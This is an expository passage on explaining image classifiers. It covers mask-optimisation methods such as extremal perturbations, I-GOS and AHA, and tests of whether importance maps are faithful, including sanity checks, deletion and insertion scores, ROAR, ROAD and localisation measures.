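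sufficiency(S) = f(image with only S visible)

necessity(S) = 1 − f(image with S hidden)

Here f is the class probability.

The two searches give different answers when evidence is redundant, for example when either of two eyes is enough for "face". Suppose a network recognises a heron from its head alone, or from its wing and legs together.

| Regions | Enough on their own? | Does hiding them destroy the class? |
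|---|---|---|
| Head | Yes | No, the wing and legs remain |
| Wing and legs | Yes | No, the head remains |
| Head and wing | Yes, but the wing is superfluous | Yes |
| Head and legs | Yes, but the legs are superfluous | Yes |

If showing more of the image never lowers the class score, a deletion that changes the classification must remove part of every sufficient region, because any sufficient region left intact would preserve the class. Having several sufficient regions therefore tends to make the necessary region larger than the smallest sufficient one.

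As with exact Shapley values, there are usually too many possible sets to try them all.

### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, made the search suitable for gradient descent by letting each mask value M lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The mask mixes the photograph I with a copy B that lacks its details, usually a blurred one:

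masked image = M · I + (1 − M) · B

A value of 1 keeps a pixel and a value of 0 replaces it. For the deletion search, they minimise

f(masked image) + λ₁ · Σ(1 − M) + λ₂ · TV(M)

The first term favours a low class probability, and the second penalizes every pixel the mask removes. TV, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it penalizes ragged masks. For example, a square hole of four cells has a border of 8 cell edges, while four scattered single-cell holes have 16 in total.

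Suppose an image has 100 cells and a class probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.1 when the mask blurs the 4 cells that show a dog's head. With λ₁ = 0.05 and no penalty for raggedness, the objective is 0.9 for the untouched image, 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 with the head blurred, and at least 5 with everything blurred, so the search should settle on the head.

Without the smoothness term, the search could easily find an adversarial mask, a scatter of tiny changes that disrupts the classification without removing any recognisable evidence. Covert and colleagues list two more safeguards in the method. It optimises a small mask and enlarges it, which rules out changes to single pixels, and it shifts the photograph randomly during the search. In the supplementary materials, the second safeguard is an average over shifts, so a mask that works only in one exact alignment scores badly.

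Fong and Vedaldi then tested whether the masks depended on the method of removing pixels. They turned the soft masks into hard-edged ones and applied them with blur, a constant colour and noise. The class probability fell quickly with all three. They also blurred boxes drawn around the marked regions. To suppress the probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%, their method needed smaller boxes on average than the comparison methods did.

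### Fixing the area in advance

In the example with the dog's head, raising λ₁ to 0.25 increases the loss for blurring the head to 1.1. Leaving the image alone gives a loss of 0.9, so the best mask now removes nothing. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) object that a class score, an area and a measure of raggedness have no common unit. Different weights produce different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

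They therefore fix an area a and look for the mask of that area that keeps the class score as high as possible. To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalize their squared differences from a list of zeros and ones in which the fraction of ones is a. For five pixels and an area of 40%, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so a mask with sorted values (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 1) gets a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. This penalty has a weight too, but because it only enforces the area, they set it as high as they can without causing numerical problems, and its exact value hardly matters. They build the masks from soft-edged discs, which makes them smooth without a smoothness term.

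Fong and colleagues repeat the search with mask areas from 5% to 80% of the image. The extremal perturbation is the smallest mask that reaches a chosen score, by default the score of the full photograph. For a porcupine, about 15% of the image was enough to score higher than the whole photograph. Blurring the most influential 20% lowered the score as much as blurring everything. Small masks also show which features are most distinctive to the network, such as a banjo's fret board or an elephant's tusk.

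The theoretical guarantee that no smaller mask can reach the chosen score holds only for smooth masks and the six areas tried, and only if the search finds the best mask for each area. The search also takes a lot of computation, since six areas at 1,600 steps each require 9,600 forward and backward passes. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* criticises the masks as extremely smooth, which limits how closely they can follow fine detail.

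### Using integrated gradients to guide the search

Ordinary gradient descent can take hundreds of steps and still stop at a poor mask. Saturation is one possible cause, because the gradient for a saturated feature is near zero, so the descent steps do little to hide it.

Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, use a path whose end is already known, since a mask of zeros gives the baseline image, which has a very low class score. Their method, I-GOS, scales the current mask towards zero in about 20 stages and averages the gradient over them. The average includes the part of the path where the saturated feature begins to affect the class score, so it steers the search towards hiding that feature. The penalties on area and raggedness still use their ordinary gradients.

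Each averaged gradient takes a lot of computation, so I-GOS starts with a large step and shrinks it until the objective improves enough. It usually needs only 10 to 20 steps. In an image of a Pomeranian, blurring 3.4% of the pixels lowered the class probability from 100% to 4.8%, and showing only 2.3% of the pixels gave a probability of 82.9%. Qi and colleagues can't prove that the method converges, and they report that it sometimes stops at a local optimum.

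*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by the same research group, found that I-GOS tended to break important features without covering them completely. Deleting the marked pixels stopped the network from predicting the class, but showing only those pixels didn't restore the prediction. A successor, iGOS++, optimises for both deletion and insertion, and raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at full resolution. It also adds random noise to the image and discourages mask edges inside areas of uniform colour, because adversarial masks are easier to find at high resolution.

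The fine masks proved useful on a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. iGOS++ sometimes marked a printed character in the corner of the image, while Grad-CAM highlighted only a vague area of the chest. When the researchers blurred the chest and kept the character, the network still diagnosed COVID-19. Removing such characters from the data significantly improved the network's performance on new images.

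### Many images have several sufficient regions

While developing I-GOS, the group noticed that in some photographs, including one of a school bus, a small patch was enough for a confident classification, but removing it made little difference. To find out how common this was, they divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7-by-7 grids and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. They used a beam search, which keeps several promising sets at each step instead of only the best one, so it can find more than one minimal set.

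About 80% of the images had a sufficient region covering no more than 20% of the area. About 30% had more than one such region, if two regions could share one patch. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), which introduced the method, reports an average of two regions per image with no overlap and five with at most one shared patch. If both sets of figures describe the same images, a minority of the images must have most of the regions. The 70% with at most one region can add no more than 0.7 to the average of five, so the other 30% must average about 14.

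A single mask for one of these images correctly marks one region that is enough for the label, but a reader may wrongly conclude that covering it would change the label. An average over many masks, such as a RISE map, may mark all the regions but doesn't show which combinations are enough.

The group's alternative, the structured attention graph, shows several sufficient regions and, below each one, how the confidence changes when one or two patches are removed. In a study with 100 participants, people who saw these graphs correctly predicted the network's response to partly hidden images 86% of the time, compared with 57% without them. They took about 70% longer than people who saw ordinary heatmaps.

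Redundancy also depends on the type of network. Jiang (2024), in *Comparing the Decision Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation*, describes CNNs as more "disjunctive", meaning that any of several sets of patches is enough for the classification, while some transformers build up confidence by combining many parts of the image. Transformers trained on a CNN's outputs become more like CNNs in this respect. A region that is enough for one network may therefore not be enough for another.

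### Starting the search from a good set

Other searches rank all the regions, usually superpixels, so that the first few are as informative as possible. A greedy search repeatedly adds the region that raises the class probability most. It can miss regions that work only in combination. Suppose region A alone gives a class probability of 0.4, and B and C give 0.3 each. If A with either of the others gives 0.5, but B and C together give 0.9, a greedy search picks A first and misses the best pair.

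Gu and colleagues' paper, from July 2026, proposes two ways to find a better starting set. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups, tests each group alone, and then tests pairs of the most promising groups. TRACE looks directly for the best set of a fixed size. With 64 regions and sets of 8, there are about 4.4 billion possibilities, of which TRACE tests at most 160:

1. Draw 32 random sets of 8 regions and run the network on each, with everything else hidden.
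2. Keep the 7 sets with the highest class probability.
3. Make the regions in those sets more likely to appear in the next draw.
4. After five rounds, return the best set found.

The result can serve as a mask by itself. To get a full ranking, Gu and colleagues order the regions in the set, keep the first few that together reach 80% of the set's score, and rank the rest with a greedy search.

On photographs that the networks classified correctly, TRACE raised the greedy search's insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 for CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained on images with captions. The score rose from 0.668 to 0.685 for a CNN trained the same way, and from 0.841 to 0.848 for ResNet-101, a conventional classifier. CoPAIR scored higher than TRACE on the caption-trained CNN (0.704) but slightly lower than plain greedy search on ResNet-101 (0.839). The searches with TRACE also needed about 10% fewer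 network runs on the two CNNs. In a smaller test, starting from random sets lowered the insertion score.

These gains came with worse deletion scores, where lower is better. The score rose from 0.046 to 0.072 on the captioned CNN and from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101. This is to be expected when evidence is redundant, because the main experiments judged sets by sufficiency alone. The heron's head is an excellent first choice by that criterion, but hiding it leaves the wing and legs visible.

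Gu and colleagues also used TRACE's masks to correct two vision-language models that had wrongly answered whether an object was in a picture. With one mask per picture, one model gave the right answer in 255 of 270 cases and the other in 288 of 300. The best competing method corrected 196 and 211, respectively.

### Networks trained to produce the mask

All these searches start from scratch for each image. A trained explainer is a second network that learns from many images how to mark the evidence for one particular classifier, so it can produce a map for a new image in a single pass.

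Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained an explainer that outputs a separate mask for every class. During training, the classifier's weights stay fixed, and the explainer minimises a sum of four terms:

- The classifier should give the correct labels when it sees only the marked region.
- It should be as undecided as possible between classes when it sees only the rest.
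- The mask should be small, within set limits.
- The mask should be smooth.

The first two terms stand for sufficiency and necessity, and the other two resemble the penalties in Fong and Vedaldi's objective.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train an explainer directly on the deletion and insertion scores. These scores depend only on how the map orders the pixels. A slight change to the map usually leaves the order alone, so the gradient is zero, and the scores jump when two pixels swap places. Their method, AHA, replaces the strict order with a soft one. If two regions have nearly equal values, one might count as 60% first and 40% second, and the other as the reverse. The first step of the deletion test then hides 60% of one and 40% of the other. These percentages change smoothly with the map, so the explainer can learn from them.

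During training, AHA ranks the cells of grids that vary from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28, which makes it harder to exploit individual pixels. The trained explainer gives a value for every pixel. A user can refine the map for an image by training the explainer on that image for a few more steps.

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the transformer ViT-B/16. TIS, one of the competitors, removes sets of patches, and MDA optimises the deletion and insertion scores separately for each image. LeGrad uses gradients of the attention values. The deletion and insertion columns average the results of replacing hidden pixels with three reference images: black, grey and a blurred copy. The next three columns give insertion minus deletion for each reference.

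| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference, black | Difference, grey | Difference, blur | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.227 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.351 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.380 | 0.401 | 0.419 | 0.006 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.443 | 0.460 | 0.464 | 13.645 |
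| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 1.167 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.450 | 0.466 | 0.504 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.493 | 0.518 | 0.571 | 0.547 |

In one pass, AHA comes close to TIS in about a seventieth of the time, and with three refinement steps it is the best method in the table. Training takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. The time AHA saves per image makes up for this training time after roughly 1,200 images compared with MDA and 14,000 compared with TIS.

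The reference image changes the scores of these seven methods but not their order. A blurred reference gives every method its highest difference, and it raises AHA's more than most. The order changes under MDA's own test, which uses 5,000 images classified with high confidence, a black reference for deletion and a blurred one for insertion. On that test, MDA scores 0.624 and TIS 0.565, while AHA scores highest, with 0.716 in one pass.

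AHA has an advantage because it is trained on the same objective used to test it. On ROAD, a test that fills the gaps less conspicuously, one-pass AHA still narrowly beat TIS (0.555 against 0.543). On another test, which takes the size of the importance values into account, MDA was slightly better than AHA (0.497 against 0.471). AHA's results therefore don't come only from training on the test, but its lead is smaller on other tests.

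### Does a trained explainer mark the evidence or the object?

A trained explainer could learn to recognise objects and mark them. This would usually be right, because most photographs contain the object they are labelled with and most classifiers use it. It would fail when the classifier relies on something else, which is when an explanation is most useful.

The design of both explainers makes this worry reasonable. Stalder and colleagues train their explainer on the correct labels rather than the classifier's predictions, partly so that it can mark objects the classifier misses. They argue that this does little harm if the classifier is nearly always right on the training images. Their explainer also has an architecture designed for outlining objects, although they trained it from scratch to keep out knowledge from other datasets. AHA is built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model,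 so its sharp outlines may come as much from DINOv3 as from the classifier.

Schinagl and colleagues retrained the classifier with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses, until it recognised all sunglasses images with the circle. They then used the explainer they had trained for the original classifier. In one pass, it marked the usual features of sunglasses but not the circle. Over five refinement steps with the retrained classifier, the importance moved to the circle. The explainer had not been trained on the retrained classifier, so the first result shows that an explainer can go out of date, but not whether one trained on the retrained classifier would have found the circle.

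They also tested how well an explainer made for one transformer explains another. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for correctly classified images, without refinement.

| Classifier used to make the map | Classifier tested | AHA | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | 0.715 | 0.624 |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | 0.650 | 0.473 |
| ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | 0.708 |
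| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | 0.683 | 0.612 |

AHA loses only 6% to 9% of its score when tested on a classifier it wasn't trained for, which Schinagl and colleagues present as a strength. They suggest that classifiers which get an image right tend to use similar evidence. But on ViT-B/16, an explainer trained for the other network scored higher than the maps that MDA had optimised for ViT-B/16 itself, so an explainer can do well on this test with little information about the particular classifier. The small loss shows that AHA learns something specific to its classifier, but most of its score could come from locating objects. Scoring a plain outline of the object in the same way would help to test this, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

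When a classifier may rely on a shortcut, searching the individual image is safer than using a single pass through a trained explainer. Such a search revealed the COVID-19 network's reliance on a printed character. AHA's refinement steps perform a brief version of this search, taking about half a second per image.

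## Testing whether an importance map is faithful to the network

A trained explainer such as AHA can get good deletion and insertion scores largely by outlining the object, so a good score doesn't show that its maps are faithful. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the correct map to compare them with. Even a person who can outline the dog in a photograph doesn't know which pixels made the network answer "dog".

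Researchers therefore test whether a map behaves as a faithful one should. For example, changing the network should change the map, and removing the marked pixels should lower the class score. Each test can still pass some unfaithful maps or fail some faithful ones.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a neural network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that the detector's output looks strikingly like some importance maps. They proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

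The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, from the output back towards the image. After each step, the researchers recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and also on smaller networks that recognise digits or clothing. Replacing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned.

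In the label test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. This network has memorised its training images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If its importance maps match those of a normally trained network, the maps can't reflect the relation between images and labels.

| Method | What happened to its maps | Result |
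|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially in both tests | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed in both tests | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed with random weights, and still marked most of the digit with shuffled labels | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed with random weights | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Kept the object's outline, but the signs changed | Mixed |

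A four-pixel example shows how the mixed result arises. Suppose the pixels are (0, 0, 1, 1), like part of a white digit on black, and a linear model has weights (3, −1, 2, 1). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 2, 1). Replacing the weights with random ones, (−1, 2, 1, −2), gives (0, 0, 1, −2). Without the signs, both maps mark the same two pixels, because the black pixels get zero whatever the weights are. In tests on Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of scrambling, although the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost immediately.

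The failure of guided backpropagation fits Nie and colleagues' proof that the method roughly reconstructs the image. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a similar failure in class activation methods that use only activations, not gradients. Scrambling the final part of the classifier barely changed these methods' maps.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Two maps can also agree because the image contains only one thing to mark. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a digit contains only the digit. Even an untrained network responds to the digit's edges, so its map may mark the digit, as a trained network's map should. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

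They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use something different from what an untrained network responds to:

- Half of the digits lost their bottom half, and the network had to tell whether a digit was complete.
- Some pictures contained a digit and an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy.
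- Each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only the one from a fixed group of classes determined the label. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

Guided backpropagation passed. In the published examples, it marked the digit for one network and the added shape for the other. It also marked only the espresso, not the baboon, for a trained network, but marked both for an untrained one.

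These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on training, but not that it can distinguish between classes the same network has learned, which was Nie and colleagues' other complaint. The network that had to ignore the baboon may simply have stopped responding to baboons. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the randomisation test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones, since both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass their version.

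Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show how easy it can be. A common measure of similarity between maps, SSIM, compares small patches and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, two identical patches give 1, while two unrelated ones give 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. An importance function that returned new random noise every time would therefore pass almost perfectly. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

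Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers change. The upper layers can't respond to a pixel if the intact lower layers don't. They scrambled the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that smooth areas such as a lake and grass stayed unimportant. Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, can change even less. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after scrambling one layer were clearly correlated.

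This argument applies to partly scrambled networks, but it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same after the weights in every layer were randomized. A method that fails the full test on a varied set of tasks is therefore suspect, but passing is only weak evidence that a method is faithful.

### Removing pixels in order of importance

Removal tests change the image but not the network. In the original version, called pixel flipping, Bach and colleagues flipped black-and-white pixels one at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the class score should fall quickly.

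Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most important first, and averaged the fall in the class score f over the steps:

average drop = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x₀) − f(x_k)]

Here x₀ is the original image, x_k is the image after k squares are removed, L is the total number of squares removed, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. Samek and colleagues removed 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and repeated this ten times with new random values. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, layer-wise relevance propagation produced the largest drop, followed by DeconvNet and then gradient maps. Some of the researchers also developed layer-wise relevance propagation, although the test doesn't use that method's rules.

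On one of the collections, gradient maps did worse than a random order. The researchers attribute this to the classifier having been trained on a different collection of scenes. A gradient measures local changes, which may be meaningless for images unlike the training data.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the deletion and insertion scores that most later papers use. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability plotted against the share of pixels removed.

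| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion score | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.54 |
| Probability, map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Each strip under the curve is a quarter wide and as high as the average of its two ends. For map A, the area is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325. Map A ranks the important quarters higher, so it has the lower deletion score and the larger average drop. Both measures depend only on the order of the regions. A map with the values 10, 9, 1 and 0 scores the same as one with 10, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, although the two give very different impressions of how much each region matters.

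Insertion restores the pixels in the same order, starting from a heavily blurred image. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion to avoid creating new shapes. For deletion they used a constant colour, because small blurred regions often remain recognisable. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. The four methods ranked in the same order on insertion, and on both tests with VGG-16.

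These tests can disagree. When evidence is redundant, as with the heron's head, a region can score well on insertion and poorly on deletion. Removal and randomisation tests can also contradict each other. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on tests that randomise the network's weights, but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on tests that replace parts of the image with blur. Many of these researchers had worked on layer-wise relevance propagation, a possible source of bias, but guided backpropagation is not their method and showed the same reversal.

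The contradiction may arise because guided backpropagation marks strong edges, and objects usually have more of them than the background does. Covering edges damages most classifications, so a map can do well in a removal test even if it depends little on the particular network.

### Retraining and better fillings

Missingness bias affects removal tests too. The class probability may fall because the damaged image looks strange, not because it has lost evidence for the class. The bias can also vary between maps, since removing the pixels marked by a speckled map leaves hundreds of small holes, while a smooth map leaves one large hole, and these patterns may affect the network differently.

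In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed importance maps for whole collections of images, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks on the altered images. Because the new networks were trained on images with replaced pixels, any loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. Removing the pixels that a good importance function ranks highest should cause a large loss.

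The results were poor for most methods. On ImageNet, replacing a random 90% of the pixels and retraining lowered accuracy only from about 77% to about 64%, which shows how much redundant information photographs contain. Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy maps and one that takes their variance, did clearly better.

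ROAR, however, measures how well a method finds the information in a dataset, which may differ from the information that one network uses. For example, a network might recognise faces from the left eye alone, and a faithful map would mark that eye. Once that eye is removed from the images, a new network trained on them can learn to use the right eye and be just as accurate. The map would then fail the test, even though it correctly showed what the original network used.

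Another problem, which Yao Rong and colleagues found in 2022, is that the shape of the holes can reveal the class. If a map marks every pixel of a handwritten 3, removing those pixels leaves a 3-shaped hole, and a retrained network can recognize the digit from the hole. A precise map could therefore score worse than a vague one.

Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise.

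ROAD needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of ROAR's computation, and it made different versions of the removal test agree more closely. The images still don't look fully natural, because ROAD fills a large hole with a smooth patch of colour. Like blur, it also preserves some information about what it replaced.

### How the test's settings change the verdict

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much these choices matter on a medical task. Their transformer classified MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. They tested seven kinds of map on 116 scans and removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, kept the transformer from using the patch.

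The table gives deletion scores for five of the orders tried. Grad-SAM and gradient attention rollout both combine attention weights with gradients, but rollout follows attention through all the layers.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
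| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so a few patches probably disrupted the classifier's output wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random, so a test using only black patches would have wrongly suggested that all the maps were useless.

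Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the filling changes which method ranks first, Grad-CAM or gradient attention rollout. The gaps between the two methods are much smaller than their margins of error, so the study doesn't show that either is better under any filling. The evidence for a difference between black patches and attention masking is far stronger.

Plain attention maps are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM's depend on the class being explained, so comparing them directly mixes the quality of the method with the benefit of class information. To separate the two, the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over all three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random score of 0.512, while last-layer attention scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from information about the class.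 The comparison is rather artificial, though, because nobody would choose to use Grad-CAM that way.

The result can also depend on the size of the removed patches and on whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct one. Poolpol and colleagues named both settings but did not vary them. The choice of class could matter a great deal because the classifier labeled only 57% of the scans correctly. When a prediction is wrong, a faithful map marks the pixels that drove the error, so removing them may raise the probability of the correct class.

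### Tests with a known answer

An experimenter who controls what the network can use knows at least part of the correct importance map. The experimenter can plant a feature in the training images, such as the bright corner that revealed the digit or the white circle on photographs of sunglasses. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks use planted features too. Experimenters can also generate whole scenes by computer. In CLEVR-XAI, published in 2020, a network answers questions about simple geometric objects, and the objects that determine the answer serve as the correct region.

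Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) object in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a network trained on scenes with a planted feature may still use something the designers did not intend. High accuracy makes this less likely when only one cue predicts the label, but it can't show which part of an object the network relies on. It also helps to check that removing the planted feature changes the prediction before judging a map by whether it marks that feature.

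Khakzar and colleagues avoid training altogether. They take a finished network and generate the input, using the same gradient ascent as activation maximisation. Each input is an image of random noise with one or two generated patches, and they designed four situations:

- **A patch with no effect:** One patch produces class A. A second produces class B but leaves the output for A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. The map for A should ignore the second patch.
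- **Two classes:** Each patch produces its own class, so the map should move from one patch to the other when the class changes.
- **One class:** A single patch produces A and has no effect on B. The map for B should not mark it.
- **Redundant patches:** Either patch alone produces the same output for A as both together. Khakzar and colleagues want both to get credit.

The first situation uses 1,000 generated inputs. In the table, the score for the patch with no effect compares that patch's importance with the map's total importance. The score for two classes measures how much the two maps overlap inside the patches, where 1 means they are identical. The last two scores are correlations. IBA adds noise to a network's internal activations and keeps only the information the network needs for its prediction. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values with a backward pass similar to DeepLIFT's.

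| Method | No effect (lower is better) | Two classes (lower is better) | One class (lower is better) | Redundant patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 | −0.571 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
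| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

Grad-CAM was the only method that did well on the first three tests. Guided backpropagation scored best on redundant patches, but it also marked patches that had no effect. Khakzar and colleagues point out that it probably marks both redundant patches because it marks everything.

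Some of the other low scores reflect what a method measures. Extremal perturbation looks for the smallest region that preserves the class score, so with two redundant patches it is right to choose one. The gradient measures the effect of small changes, so a patch can have a large gradient even if removing the whole patch changes nothing. The correlation is also a doubtful measure of equal credit, because it measures whether the two importance values rise and fall together across inputs. A method that gave both patches nearly the same value every time could still have a correlation close to zero.

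DeepSHAP's result is harder to justify, since the true Shapley value of a patch with no effect is zero. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that its backward pass is the cause. A proof about an exact quantity may not hold for the approximation that people run. However, the test inputs are bright patches on noise, which look nothing like photographs, and the generation procedure only approximately enforces the intended behaviour.

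### Comparing the map with the object

Localisation tests use the outlines or boxes that people have already drawn for many image collections. They are cheap and need no damaged images. The simplest is the pointing game, which counts how often the map's strongest point falls on the object. Other measures use more of the map:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance rank accuracy | If the object has K pixels, the share of the map's top K pixels that lie on it | 3 of the top 4 pixels lie on a 4-pixel object: 0.75 |
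| Share of importance | Importance on the object divided by total importance | 6 of 8 units lie on the object: 0.75 |
| Overlap | The area in both the marked region and the object, divided by the area in either | 3 pixels in both, 5 in either: 0.6 |

Petsiuk and colleagues ran the pointing game on PASCAL VOC photographs. With VGG-16, RISE was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 75.5% for DeconvNet. With ResNet-50, CAM was slightly better than RISE (90.6% against 88.9%).

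A faithful map can still score badly. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars partly from the road. A map that marks the road is correct about the network, but it loses points because the road lies outside the car's box. The evidence can also be an absence, such as the gap on the left of the handwritten 3. A network may also need only a small part of the object. If a dog covers 1,000 pixels and the network uses only the 100 pixels of its face, a perfectly faithful map has an overlap of only 0.1 with the dog.

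An unfaithful map can also be well localised, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note, if the network uses context while the map marks the object. A good localisation score is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if we have separate reason to think the network uses the object. Measuring the share of importance inside a box also doesn't help find shortcuts, because a map that correctly reveals one will usually score lower.

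### Do larger networks give better-localised maps?

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 networks from three families, with 7 million to 303 million parameters. Seven were trained from scratch and four had been pretrained on other images. The networks classified pets and detected COVID-19 or a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. For each network, they computed five kinds of importance map and compared them with outlines of the animal or the diseased area. They repeated the experiments with three random starting points.

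They used relevance rank accuracy and a new measure, dual-polarity precision, which averages the share of positive importance inside the outline and the share of negative importance outside it. If 6 of 8 positive units lie inside and 3 of 5 negative units lie outside, the dual-polarity precision is (0.75 + 0.6)/2 = 0.675.

The largest network had the best score in only 11 of 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes in the same family. A smaller network matched or beat it in another 31 where the differences were significant, and the remaining 48 had no significant difference. Most differences were small. Pretraining didn't help consistently either. In 60 comparisons, pretrained networks did better in 15, and networks trained from scratch did as well or better in another 15 where the differences were significant.

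The scores look less informative when compared with chance. A map that ranks pixels at random has an expected rank accuracy equal to the share of the image inside the outline.

| Task | Average share of image inside the outline | Rank accuracy, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 |
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 |

Many of the maps were barely better than random, and the same is true of their dual-polarity precision. A uniform positive map would score half the share of the image inside the outline, or about 0.15 for pets, and Grad-CAM scored between 0.155 and 0.225. Cedro and Chlebus instead compare Grad-CAM's scores with a baseline of zero, because Grad-CAM has no negative values.

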